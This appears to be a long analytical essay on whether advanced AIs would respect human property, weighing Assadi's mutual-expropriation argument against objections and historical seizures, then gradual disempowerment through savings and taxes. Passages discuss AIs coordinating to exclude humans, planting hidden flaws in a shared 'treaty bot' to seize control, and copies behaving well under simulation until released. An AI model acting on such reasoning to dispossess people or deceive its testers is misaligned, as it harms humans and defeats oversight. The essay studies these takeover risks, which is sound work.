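These programs are also far easier to read than the billions of numbers in a neural network. Assadi notes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and more like brains than like formally verifiable software. An AI that showed a partner its genuine code would still have to convince the partner that its neural network wouldn't rewrite that code later.

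A partner might not need to understand the network if it could run a copy. Assadi said that before starting a business with someone, he would love to simulate them in a thousand situations and see whether they committed fraud. But a copy that suspected it was in a simulation could behave well until it was out, so this has the same weakness as ordinary testing. Assadi thought humans could take part too, through digital copies of their brains or models trained on human data. Filan expected that to cost much more than simulating an AI. Assadi replied that the expense might be a reason not to employ humans but wouldn't be enough to exclude them from the property system, given how much capital was at stake.

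AIs could also enforce their agreement by building a new AI together, which Assadi calls a treaty bot. One party might hide a flaw in it during construction and use the flaw to take control later. A less skilled party might not find the flaw, or might be unable to help with the design at all. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the same weakness would keep humans out of such deals, because people couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

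If only the most capable AIs could check a treaty bot, however, weaker AIs would have to trust it without checking, as humans would. A rule that gave property only to AIs with superior coordination would therefore exclude some AIs along with the humans, and it could exclude more whenever somebody invented a better way to coordinate. Assadi's argument is strongest in this situation, provided that the excluded AIs still do work that the others need.

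Filan thought AIs might find a way of coordinating that was as far beyond human language as language is beyond anything animals have. He said it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every such advance. Assadi wanted concrete examples, but Filan could offer few because he was describing something people might be unable to understand. Filan noted that Assadi's argument could still hold after several more advances, because after each one the leading AIs would still have to worry about being left out of the next. The danger is greatest if only one advance remains and every AI that matters makes it.

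Inspection is also limited because nobody can inspect an AI that doesn't exist yet, however good the technology. Ten AIs could satisfy themselves that none of them would rob the others and still not know what their successors would do. A treaty bot could help only if it controlled who could build new AIs and on what terms.

### Property for AIs only

AIs might be able to exclude humans without any special ability to coordinate, by respecting only each other's property. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this would make AIs distrust each other. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he might steal from you. Likewise, an AI that saw another AI take human property might have no reason to think its own property was less safe.

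Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make all the big decisions too, by running across a board marked with options. It's easy to predict that humans would end up with almost all the power, even though nobody could predict when they would revolt. Yudkowsky and Soares think a world in which slow, stupid primates own nearly everything would look as odd to AIs as the mouse city does to humans.

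Nobody has ever recognised a hen's claim to her eggs, so the man breaks no rule by taking them. Human owners would start with claims that everyone recognised, so an AI that took a human's house would be breaking a rule that also protected its own property. The mice do have recognised claims, at least on paper, which makes their city the harder case for Assadi. But humans, unlike mice, could sign a lease, notice a theft or hire a lawyer, with an AI's help if necessary.

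A baby who inherits a house may be a closer comparison. The baby can't do any of those things either, and adults rarely take babies' houses. But every adult used to be a baby and many have children, so this example depends on sympathy, which Assadi doesn't want his argument to rely on.

Assadi prefers the example of Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, and might not even after ten years of lessons, but Amazon still doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi concludes that agents can take part in whatever level of commerce they understand, and that they keep their place in it when others move on to something more complicated, provided that all started in the same property system.

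The example of Amazon and the ice-cream seller shows that a large gap in sophistication need not lead to robbery. But the police would stop Amazon from robbing him, so the example doesn't show what the stronger party would do if nothing stopped it. The police, the judges and the voters behind them also have more in common with the seller than with a corporation. If AIs did the policing and judging, they would have more in common with the stronger party. The seller also still works. He would be a better stand-in for a rentier if he had stopped selling ice cream years ago and lived on the rent from his pitch.

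Grace argues that humans don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. Ants also never shared a property system with people. Assadi extended the argument to mosquitoes, which people might otherwise pay in fake blood to leave them alone. Filan worried that AIs would see humans much as humans see ants. People can follow an instruction to sweep a floor, but the jobs worth paying for might involve ideas that no human could grasp. Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans might seem little more than statues to a mind that thinks fast enough. These gaps would hurt people who hope to find work, but they matter less to people who live off their property, who only need others to understand that they own it.

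Some animals seem to understand a claim about as simple as that one. Filan pointed out that pigs don't want to die, and that people kill them anyway. If everyone had whatever rights they could understand, pigs would have a right to life.

Assadi again replied that animals show no such restraint. Feral hogs and cattle sometimes kill people, and he was sure chickens would too if they were the size of dinosaurs. He thought a lot more people might be vegetarian if animals never attacked each other, though he admitted he had no idea what would happen.

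If AIs hold back only because they fear later AIs, their potential victims' behaviour doesn't matter. Reciprocity may still help Assadi's argument by giving AIs a way to decide whom to leave alone. "Leave alone anyone who leaves others alone" is a simple rule that could cover humans and AIs but not pigs, and an AI could keep following it after becoming obsolete. But good behaviour shows very little once humans are too weak to harm anyone, because AIs can't tell whether they are peaceful or just helpless. Bad behaviour would still count against them, and Assadi said he was not at all optimistic about what would happen to humans who carried out a lot of terrorism against AIs.

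He also argued that people have a special reason to kill pigs, which is that pigs taste good. An AI that wanted raw materials would gain very little from human bodies, because most of the matter that people control is outside their bodies. That may be some comfort to people who fear for their lives, but it's a bad sign for their property, since the AI would want the things they own.

### What makes a boundary between owners hold

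When a rule takes property from some owners but not others, the owners it spares will feel safe if they can tell whom it applies to and don't expect it to apply to them later.

| Who may own property | Can AIs see where the line runs? | Could an AI inside the line end up outside it? |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant AI | Yes | Only if a stronger rival appears |
| AIs with superior coordination | Only if they can test for the skill | Yes, when someone finds a better method |
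| AIs that still do useful work | Mostly | Yes, when it becomes obsolete |
| All AIs, but no humans | Yes, apart from cases like digital copies of people | No |

By this standard, a rule against humans is the hardest of the three for Assadi to answer. An AI can lose its job or fall behind its rivals, but it can't become human. Seeing humans robbed would therefore alarm it only if it thought the robbers had chosen them for being useless or weak.

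A weak AI might have trouble telling whether it would be robbed next. The victims would be human, unproductive and nearly defenceless, so the robbery alone wouldn't show which trait had made them targets. The robbers could promise to rob only humans, but they would say the same if they planned to rob weaker AIs too. AIs that could read each other's minds could check the promise. This kind of coordination would therefore make a rule against humans safer for AIs, even if they never adopted a rule based on coordination itself. If AIs couldn't check, a weak one would have to consider what the strong ones could gain by robbing it. In the coalition model, the strong sometimes stop after one purge and sometimes continue.

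Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against humans. He says most ways of dividing up the world, even natural ones, don't lead to war, and he sees no reason why future alliances shouldn't include both humans and AIs. He expects the distinction between the two to become important if humans deny AIs rights, since all AIs would then share a grievance. That is plausible, but the distinction would still exist if AIs had the same rights as humans, and AIs could ignore it for decades and then act on it if they had a reason to.

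A shared legal origin for human and AI property helps human owners partly because everyone already follows the existing rule, so somebody would have to organise a change. It could also mix the two kinds of owners' property so thoroughly that AIs couldn't take the humans' share without damaging their own. How well this mixing protects humans depends on the kind of property. Suppose a company that runs a factory has 100 shares, of which humans own 60 and AIs own 40. If the AIs cancel the humans' shares, each of their own goes from 1% of the company to 2.5%, and they don't have to divide the factory or stop running it.

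The gains would be very uneven, however. An AI with shares in a company that had no human shareholders would get nothing from the cancellation. An AI that rented flats to humans would lose their rent, and one that had lent money to humans might never be repaid. The AIs that stood to lose would have a reason to defend the old rule even if none of them expected their own claims to be cancelled next.

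## What past expropriations did to other people's property

AIs might take the robbery of humans as a warning about their own property, or as something that only happens to humans. People have often had to make the same judgment when another group's property was taken. After those seizures, did other owners lose their property too, or invest less because they expected to lose it?

### Russia after 1917

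Assadi's main historical example is War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks seized factories and grain between 1918 and 1921. On AXRP he said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people.

Russia was also fighting a civil war in those years, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the damage came from confiscation. Markevich and Harrison (2011) try to separate the two causes in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* by estimating national income for each year from 1913 to 1928. They combine production records for nine farm products, sixty industrial products and several other activities, and value everything at 1913 prices. The table gives their estimates for the territory that later became the Soviet Union, as percentages of the 1913 level.

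| Year | National income | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry | Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 82 | 73 | 78 | 80 |
| 1918 | 50 | 31 | 73 | 61 |
| 1919 | 43 | 17 | 49 | 53 |
| 1920 | 42 | 17 | 44 | 50 |
| 1921 | 38 | 16 | 49 | 45 |
| 1925/26 | 96 | 89 | 91 | 104 |

Markevich and Harrison conclude, mainly from the timing, that confiscation did more damage than the fighting. Output fell fastest before 1919, the year the Red and White armies fought hardest. Half of the total decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, the year the Bolsheviks nationalised it. When the fighting died down, the economy stayed at about 40% of its pre-war level. It began to recover only in 1922, after the government had brought back private trade and small private firms.

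The timing also fits other explanations. More than a fifth of the fall in national income in 1918 was due to the disappearance of the old army, because these accounts treat soldiers' services as income. Factories lost their war orders at about the same time. Transport fell by nearly three-quarters that year, but confiscation can't explain much of that because the state had owned most of the railways before the revolution. The records are also worst for 1918.

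Civil war alone can do this much damage. Markevich and Harrison note that production fell by half in the Confederacy during the American Civil War, and by more than a quarter in Spain in the 1930s. War Communism probably made Russia's collapse deeper and longer, but nobody can say by how much.

There is better evidence that expropriation spread from one group of owners to another. Russian peasants divided up the landlords' estates in 1917 and 1918 with the new government's approval. Within months, armed squads were taking the peasants' grain. Since the squads took any surplus, the peasants had no reason to grow more than they needed to live on. Famine followed in 1921, after three very bad harvests in a row. Less than ten years later, Stalin's government took the land as well.

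The Bolsheviks did not nationalise most small workshops until November 1920, but the workshops' output had already fallen by a third in 1919. Their owners may have cut production because they expected to be expropriated next, but they may also just have run out of fuel and materials, as larger factories did.

Other owners in Russia could tell they were in danger from the Bolsheviks' stated policies, without inferring it from what happened to the landlords. According to *The case for AI property rights*, the Bolsheviks' 1919 platform promised to prepare for the abolition of money. The Soviet constitution of 1918 denied the vote to people who lived on interest or rent. The Russian case is therefore evidence of what happens when a government threatens nearly all owners, but not of whether robbing one group would frighten owners whom the robbers had promised to leave alone.

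### Seizures aimed at one group

English monasteries in the 1530s resembled the retired bus driver more than Russia's factory owners did, because they lived largely on rents, had no soldiers, and had held land under the same law as their neighbours for centuries. They owned perhaps a quarter of the land in England. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII's government closed them all and took their estates, most of which the Crown later sold or gave away.

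*The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2021) uses a royal survey of 1535 to compare parishes where monastic income was high with parishes where it was low. After the Dissolution, the parishes with high monastic income had more gentry, more farming innovation, higher yields and a larger share of people working outside agriculture, and they eventually became more industrial. Heldring and colleagues attribute this to commerce, because the new owners could sell the land, which the monasteries could not, and because feudal tenures burdened monastic land less than the land around it.

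The largest seizure of land in early modern England did not stop people from investing in that land. But this evidence comes from comparing parishes. If the seizure had made every landowner in England more nervous and led them to invest a little less, all parishes would have been affected alike, and the comparison would not show it.

Parliament's act of 1536 covered only religious houses with an income below £200 a year, and it praised the larger ones for how well they kept their religion. Some abbots of those larger houses sat in the House of Lords that passed the act, and by 1540 they had lost their own houses. In 1547 the government also took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. Lay landowners were safer, and many bought monastic land. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, Parliament and the Pope had to let the buyers keep it because they had become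 a powerful group with a strong interest in secure titles.

In Nazi Germany, Jewish owners lost their businesses through forced sales and liquidations, and large companies pushed out managers of Jewish origin. *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) studies the managers, so it provides only indirect evidence about seized firms. It covers the senior managers of all 655 German companies listed in Berlin in 1932 and uses more than 240,000 daily share prices from 1929 to 1943. People of Jewish origin held 15.8% of the senior posts in 1932 and practically none by 1938.

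They found that companies that had employed Jewish managers lost an average of 22% of their senior managers. Share prices at these companies fell by about 10% relative to companies that had employed none, and had not recovered by 1943. The total loss in market value was roughly 1.8% of Germany's national product.

Most of this seems to reflect the loss of skilled people. Prices fell only at companies where the Jewish managers had made up much of the university-educated management or provided many of the links to other firms. Huber and colleagues also checked whether companies that had never employed a Jewish manager suffered if other companies in their region or industry had employed one. The estimated effects were negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. As with the English parishes, this comparison would miss a fear that affected every company equally.

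Share prices under the Nazis come closer to a test of property itself. Shares in companies that the regime regarded as Jewish fell after 1935 and recovered by 1943, once non-Jews had taken over all of the companies. Investors apparently thought the new owners' titles were good, although they almost certainly knew how those owners had got them.

Historians disagree about how safe non-Jewish owners felt. Hayes (2008), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, describes several ways the state pressured them. It forced the sale of the Junkers aircraft company in 1933. In 1937 it effectively confiscated the steel companies' Salzgitter iron ore fields, after Hermann Göring hinted that he would use the laws against economic sabotage on anyone who resisted. In October 1938 industrialists met to discuss Göring's demand for another billion Reichsmarks of exports. A memorandum of the meeting,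 probably by the steel executive Ernst Poensgen, warned that the state would expropriate them if it found their performance unsatisfactory.

Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that private firms kept ample freedom to choose what to produce and where to invest, and that the state generally respected freedom of contract even in war-related projects. Hayes calls their main claims half-truths, because a few seizures were enough to intimidate everyone else. But he agrees that the regime preferred to offer incentives and used force against companies only in important cases. The regime also sold state holdings in banks and other firms to private buyers.

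The industrialists Hayes describes feared missing the government's targets. They could have feared this even if no Jewish owner had lost anything, so it isn't good evidence for Assadi's argument. German companies also don't seem to have defended Jewish owners to protect themselves, and many took the chance to buy their property.

Foreign oil and mining companies had more reason to expect that a seizure elsewhere would affect them. Algeria, Libya and Iraq took over large foreign oil interests in the early 1970s, Chile nationalised its big copper mines in 1971, and Venezuela took over its oil industry in 1976. The economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" to explain why such companies were vulnerable to seizure. A government needs a foreign company to find the oil and pay for the wells, but once the wells are running and local engineers can operate them, the company has little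 left to bargain with. A human who owned a factory run by AIs would be in a similar position.

Stephen Kobrin's *Expropriation as an Attempt to Control Foreign Firms in LDCs* (1984) covers seizures of foreign firms by developing countries from 1960 to 1979. Seizures peaked in the mid-1970s and then dropped sharply. Most governments took selected firms or industries and left other foreign firms alone. Kobrin thought seizures declined partly because governments had learned to control foreign companies through taxes and regulation.

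Michael Tomz and Mark Wright's *Sovereign Theft* (2010) compares seizures of foreign investments with defaults on foreign debt. Seizures were most common in the 1960s and 1970s, while the major waves of default came in the 1930s and 1980s. A government that took an oil company's wells was therefore not necessarily about to stop paying its bondholders. Oil companies did react to seizures from other oil companies by putting more of their exploration money into safer places such as the North Sea.

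Venezuela and Chile both took a mineral industry from foreigners, but domestic owners fared differently in the two countries. Venezuela's government paid the oil companies about $1 billion, and the nationalisation did not lead to a general attack on private property at the time. Salvador Allende's government in Chile, unlike Venezuela's, had announced that it would also take other owners' property. It had promised a transition to socialism, and it took over banks, factories and farms that belonged to Chileans.

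Huber and colleagues mention Uganda's expulsion of its Asian population in 1972. Asians made up less than 1% of the population but owned 90% of the country's businesses, and the dictator Idi Amin expelled them all. His government then took over British-owned companies too. Many of the Asians' shops and factories failed under the soldiers and officials who received them, and a later government invited the owners back. The economy lost its most experienced traders along with their property rights, so we can't tell which loss did more harm. The prospect of ruining the economy didn't protect the Asians, who were few and nearly defenceless.

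### Conquest

People who worry about AI often point to conquests in which a more advanced society met a less advanced one and took what it had. Filan named the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as one of them. Assadi replied that conquerors rarely took everything. After the conquest of Mexico, for instance, the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands. He also told a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their farms into pasture, until an official named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. (Assadi called him a Mongol nobleman, but he was a Khitan who had served the previous dynasty.)

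The conquerors in these cases spared people who were useful to them. Aztec nobles made Mexico easier to govern, Tlaxcala had fought on the Spanish side, and Chinese farmers paid taxes. None of these reasons would protect an owner who had nothing to offer.

British India is a better example for Assadi. He points out that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, but he leaves out the conflict over annexation a century earlier. From 1848 Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and in 1856 he took the large state of Awadh for alleged misrule. Many of Awadh's landlords joined the rebellion of 1857, as did dispossessed rulers such as the Rani of Jhansi. The British won, but in 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and annexations largely stopped.

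This looks a lot like mutual expropriation risk, because seizures from some owners alarmed others, and the British, who were the stronger party, decided that their policy was too dangerous. But the people they alarmed had weapons and followers, and the British wanted the remaining princes as allies.

The princes did worse when they lost that value. Independent India absorbed their states, sending its army into Hyderabad in 1948. The new constitution guaranteed them annual payments, known as privy purses, in return for giving up their territories. By 1971 the princes had no armies and the government no longer needed their cooperation, and Parliament amended the constitution to end the payments. This is a clear example of a commitment problem in which the losers were rentiers. India had also nationalised its largest banks in 1969 and was taking over its coal mines, but these measures were part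 of a wider socialist programme. Nothing suggests that bankers or mine owners suffered because of what had happened to the princes.

### The Cherokees

Assadi accepts that the United States took much more from Native Americans than most conquerors took, but he argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, for which they might need only a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Andrew Jackson instead broke the government's agreements and drove them out. According to Assadi, tribes further west learned from this that they could not trust the United States, which made later wars longer and more costly.

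The Cherokees had done nearly everything Jefferson asked. They had farms and plantations, a written constitution and a newspaper. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land, but Georgia was already surveying the land and giving it to white citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees without authority from their elected government signed a treaty giving up the territory for $5 million, and in 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokees to leave. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 of some 16,000 died in the process.

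Whether this was irrational depends on whose interests we count. Lottery winners got free land, some of it with gold. Removal across the South also opened up some of the world's best cotton land, and Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) describes how investors in New York and Boston put money into it. The federal government bore much of the cost and also fought a long, expensive war to remove the Seminoles from Florida. A policy can be bad for a country and still benefit the people who push for it. Similarly, seizing human property could be bad for AIs as a group but still benefit the AIs that did it, if they kept the gains while all AIs shared the costs.

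The effect of the broken promises is also hard to measure. Western tribes had good reason to distrust the United States after the 1830s, but settlers were also moving onto their land, and the tribes might have fought even if the earlier promises had been kept. Tribes kept signing treaties until Congress ended the practice in 1871, though they often had little choice.

The fear that Assadi describes did spread, but among other Native Americans, who also lost their land. The Creeks, Choctaws and Chickasaws had to leave in the same decade. After Congress began to break up reservations in 1887, tribal holdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. White Georgians had no reason to think that the state would give away their own farms by lottery, and they built and planted on the land they had won.

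### Tasmania

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi treats Tasmania as the most plausible case of a total expropriation that was rational for the people who carried it out. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and Assadi says its people gradually lost almost all their technology. He says they had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate. The colonists killed many of them, and the government moved the survivors to a settlement, where they died out. Assadi thinks AIs and humans would avoid this outcome because the gap between them would start out much smaller and they would already share a property system.

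Historians dispute parts of this account. Nobody has shown that Tasmanians had lost the ability to make fire, as Assadi acknowledges. The colonists also could have bargained with the Tasmanians, but mostly didn't bother to. In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), Henry Reynolds argues that the last groups to stop fighting did so under an agreement with George Augustus Robinson, the government's envoy, and expected to be able to return to their own country. The governor, George Arthur, later regretted that the colony had not made a treaty at the start.

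Assadi has suggested that even a beaten group can inflict heavy losses on those who rob it. Aboriginal Tasmanians killed more than 200 colonists in the war of the 1820s and early 1830s, according to Nicholas Clements's *The Black War* (2014). The government responded by declaring martial law and sending some 2,000 men across the island to drive them out.

Aboriginal Tasmanians also did not die out. About 200 went to the settlement on Flinders Island, where most of them died, many from disease. But some Aboriginal women had children with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait, and their descendants still live there and in the rest of Tasmania. Assadi calls this the only community of descendants, but other families descend from women who lived on the main island, such as Dolly Dalrymple and Fanny Cochrane Smith. Around 30,000 Tasmanians identified as Aboriginal in the 2021 census, though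 people dispute some of these claims. In 1995 the state returned several pieces of land to the community.

Colonists in Tasmania did not become more cautious about their own property. They fenced their land and stocked it with sheep. In 1835, some of them crossed to the mainland and started taking land from the people who lived there.

### Whose property was next

In most of these cases the danger spread to people who had something in common with the first victims.

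| Seizure | What marked the victims | Whose property went next |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1917–1921 | Living off land or capital | Peasants' grain, small firms |
| English monasteries, 1536–1540 | Belonging to a religious order | Chantries |
| Nazi Germany, 1933–1938 | Jewish ancestry | Jews in occupied countries, a few large firms |
| Oil and mining, 1970s | Foreign ownership | Other foreign firms; Chilean owners in Chile |
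| Uganda, 1972 | Asian origin | British companies |
| Cherokee removal, 1838 | Being Native American | Other tribes |
| Tasmania, 1820s and 1830s | Being Aboriginal | Aboriginal people on the mainland |

This supports the worry that AIs could adopt a rule against humans and still trust each other. Georgia farmers could not become Cherokee, so a rule against Cherokee owners did not threaten their own property. Only the Russian seizures targeted something that could later be true of almost any successful owner. A rule against owners who don't work would be closer to the Russian case.

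A limit based on size was less reliable. England's larger monasteries outlasted the smaller ones by only a few years, which fits Assadi's view that the weaker AIs would have reason to worry.

The effect on other people's property also depended on what the expropriators wanted. Henry VIII needed money and land, and he did not object to private landownership. The Bolsheviks and Allende's government objected to private ownership of large parts of the economy. An AI that wanted human-owned land for data centres would be more like Henry VIII. It could take the land and sell some of it to other AIs, which would then have a reason to defend their new titles, as the buyers of monastic land did.

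Sharing a legal system with the people who took their property gave the victims little protection. Assadi argues that shared institutions would keep humans from ending up like the Tasmanians. But England's monasteries had centuries of legal title, Germany's Jews had been full citizens since 1871, and the Cherokees had treaties and a favourable Supreme Court judgment. In all three cases the state or its leaders wanted the property or wanted the owners gone, and too few people were willing to stop them.

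### Why the cases prove less than they seem to

Even if fear of a chain reaction usually prevents the seizures that would cause one, historians would still find mostly seizures that did not spread. Suppose rulers consider 100 seizures, half of which would frighten other owners badly enough to wreck the economy. If that prospect deters rulers from 45 of those 50 and they carry out all the rest, 55 seizures take place, and 50 of them do not spread. Someone who studied only those 55 would think that robbing a minority is nearly always safe. Nobody keeps records of the seizures that rulers decided against, such as the one that Assadi imagines for Alaska.

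The examples are also few and hand-picked. Writers remember War Communism and Tasmania because they were extreme. An ordinary confiscation that slightly raised interest rates for everyone else would attract much less attention. Several of the seizures happened during wars or revolutions that would have damaged investment anyway. The more careful studies, of English parishes and German companies, compare places or firms within one country, so they can't measure a fear that the whole country shared.

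Expropriation can also spread slowly. Russian peasants lost their land more than ten years after the landlords did, and India stopped paying its former princes more than twenty years after absorbing their states. Share prices up to 1943 can't show effects that slow. A person buying a house might ignore a danger that far off, but an AI that expected to keep its savings for centuries might not.

In all of these cases, people were deciding how to treat other people. The owners they spared could usually work, pay taxes or fight, and the people taking property were never so much more capable than everyone else that they could manage alone. Uganda's Asians come closest to humans in an economy with AI agents in how much of the economy they owned, and England's monks come closest in living on rent. No past group owned that much of the economy, lived on rent and had neighbours who could do every job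 better than it could.

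## How owners can lose their property by legal means

AIs might leave all human property alone for fear that their own would be taken next, but humans could still end up poor. For example, a retired bus driver who lives on the rent from twelve parking spaces would lose his living if the tax on them rose above the rent, or if the rent no longer bought enough food. He would still be the registered owner of the spaces.

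### A shrinking share of a growing economy

Suppose humans own 90% of all wealth, AIs own 10%, and everyone's capital earns 10% a year. If humans spend 4 percentage points of that return and reinvest the rest, while AIs spend nothing, human wealth grows by 6% a year and AI wealth by 10%.

| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 1,658 | 1,174 | about 58% |
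| 100 | 30,537 | 137,806 | 18% |
| 150 | 562,500 | 16.2 million | 3% |

Humans' share falls below half in about year 60. Over the first century, their wealth and annual spending both grow about 339-fold.

The human share falls because AIs save more of their returns than humans do, and the rate of return hardly affects this. If capital earned only 4%, the human share would still drop to about 15% in a century, but human wealth would not grow. If capital earned 10% and AIs spent 2 of those 10 points on themselves, humans would still have 58% after 100 years.

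In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describe the same process among people. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich pull ever further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra machines made workers scarcer relative to machines and so raised their wages. Once machines can do all the work, they argue, this effect disappears, and nearly everything eventually belongs to those who started out rich and saved the most.

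Trammell and Patel mostly have human savers in mind. *Dos Capital*, a reply to them, objects that they tacitly assume humans will keep owning the capital. If AIs are allowed to own property, the most determined savers would presumably be AIs instructed to maximise returns.

AIs would first need some capital to save. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay by the blogger Beren, argues that they would get it because owners never capture all the value their capital produces. If 1% goes to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners' share falls to half after 69 rounds. If half goes to newcomers, the owners' share falls to 3% after five. But AIs are easy to copy, so competition could push their pay down to what it costs to run them. They would then have nothing to save, unless some had skills that others couldn't copy or people gave them money.

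Beren also doubts that humans would earn the same return as everyone else. In the Industrial Revolution, most of the growth went to new firms in new industries, and an investor who held shares in every established business would have missed it. If humans earned 6% while AIs earned 10%, human wealth would grow only sevenfold in a century, and the human share would fall below 0.5%.

Trammell and Patel disagree somewhat about how hard it would be to invest in everything. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel worried that much of the gain from AI would go to private companies that ordinary people can't invest in. Trammell replied that private firms make up well under 20% of the market value of American companies of any size, and that he expected access to get easier.

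In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht questions whether human labour would lose its whole share of income. He argues that this requires one of two extreme conditions: machines replace people perfectly in every task, or capital grows forever. For capital to grow forever, each new machine must always earn more than it loses in value plus the return savers demand for waiting. With AI hardware losing 30% of its value a year and savers wanting 3%, the return would have to stay above 33% however many machines exist. If he is right, many people would keep some wages to save from, and the human share would fall more slowly.

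### When a smaller share hurts

A smaller share does no harm where the economy can make more of what people want. Someone who can afford 339 times as many medicines and train journeys is better off, however much the AIs have. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call it relative disempowerment when people remain rich but have less and less influence over what the economy does. They still count this as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most resources to its own ends. *Dos Capital* treats owning less than others as a smaller problem, and would welcome a thousandfold rise in wealth and an end to ageing even if somebody else owned galaxies.

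The average also hides large differences in what people own. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares held by households, and the bottom half own 1%. Poorer families mostly own part of a house, and a cheap house is of little use for building or running robots. Many people could therefore gain little from a 339-fold rise in total human wealth.

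Kulveit and colleagues use "absolute disempowerment" for the worse case, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. This could happen if AIs bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5%, with few signs of a rise. But if the amount of land is fixed and its share of income stays at 5%, rents rise as fast as the whole economy. In the example, total wealth grows about 1,680-fold in a century and human wealth only 339-fold. If a household's budget grew in line with human wealth and it began by spending a tenth of that budget on land, it would need half of its budget for the same plot after 100 years, and all of it after about 122.

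People would adapt before then. They could live on less land or grow food in taller buildings, and AIs might prefer deserts or outer space. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Owning the land you live on is also a good hedge because rising rents don't force you out of your own home, though a tax on the land might.

### Taxes that treat everyone alike

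Suppose the government in the earlier example takes 7% of everyone's wealth each year. Humans earn 10%, spend 4 and pay 7, so their wealth shrinks by 1% a year and is down by almost two-thirds after a century. AIs pay the same rate, but their wealth still grows by 3% a year, even if they get nothing back. If the government spends the money on power stations and chip factories that mainly serve AIs, their wealth grows much faster. AIs would gain most from such a tax at the start, when humans would still own nine-tenths of the wealth and so pay nine-tenths of the tax.

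A heavy enough tax is expropriation by changing the law, in the sense used so far. But it may not cause the alarm among AIs that Assadi's argument relies on. An AI that sees humans pay the same rate it does has little reason to think that it will be robbed next. Trammell and Patel, who want high capital taxes to limit inequality between people, suggest that a state could perhaps equalise income from capital without setting a precedent for wider violations of personal rights. If so, AIs with political influence could tax human rentiers without making other AIs fear for their own property.

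How much the owner loses depends on the tax rate. Say the bus driver's spaces bring in 12,000 a year, but a data centre would pay 100,000 a year for the site. A tax of 20% of what the site could earn comes to 20,000 a year, so he can't afford to keep it. If he sells, the buyer keeps 80,000 a year after tax, so the price would give him a much larger income than before. At a rate of 95%, the buyer keeps only 5,000 a year, and the sale would replace less than half of his old rent.

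Owners of other kinds of capital can avoid a tax on it. An investor can leave a high-tax country by putting all new investment elsewhere. Trammell and Patel calculate that if capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country takes around a decade to have twice as much, but if capital earns 100%, it takes no more than a year. They therefore think a tax on capital would need international agreement. Albrecht argues that the burden of even a worldwide tax wouldn't stay on the owners, because they would save less until their returns recovered, and workers with fewer machines would earn lower wages. If nobody earned wages, the burden would have to fall on something else that can't escape the tax, such as land or people's daily spending.

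In the example, a tax on spending would fall only on humans, since the AIs spend nothing. Trammell and Patel note that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out in equal amounts, would be efficient in a simple model of such an economy. It would also leave humans as a group no worse off if they received all the payments. But if AIs received equal payments too, and outnumbered humans a thousand to one, humans would pay the whole tax and get back about 0.1 per cent of it. *Dos Capital* makes a related criticism of proposals by the economist Tyler Cowen, which would tax what humans consume and leave AIs untaxed.

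### Taxpayers and pensioners

Whether taxes harm humans depends on who sets them. Patel has compared AIs that support humans to taxpayers who support the old. He says an American with a six-figure salary gives roughly a fifth of it to old people, though hardly anyone would choose to give that much to a 70-year-old stranger. People pay because leaving the country or becoming an outlaw would be worse. They might leave if the rate were 99%, so he thinks humans should keep their demands on AIs modest.

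Supporting humans would also take a smaller share of income over time. In the example, human spending falls from 36% of all income in the first year to about 7% after a century.

Pensioners, however, vote in large numbers. As Grace noted, workers also spare them partly out of love for their own parents, a motive AIs would not share. And the taxpayers in Patel's comparison can't easily defy the state, but if AIs ran the tax office and the police, they would be deciding whether to collect taxes from themselves.

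Humans might keep the vote for a long time, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments look after citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent them. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that AI would make those who already hold power more effective and harder to remove. Companies that profit from AI could use the money to influence policy, which could make them richer still. AIs could also influence policy without voting if they wrote the briefing papers and the news.

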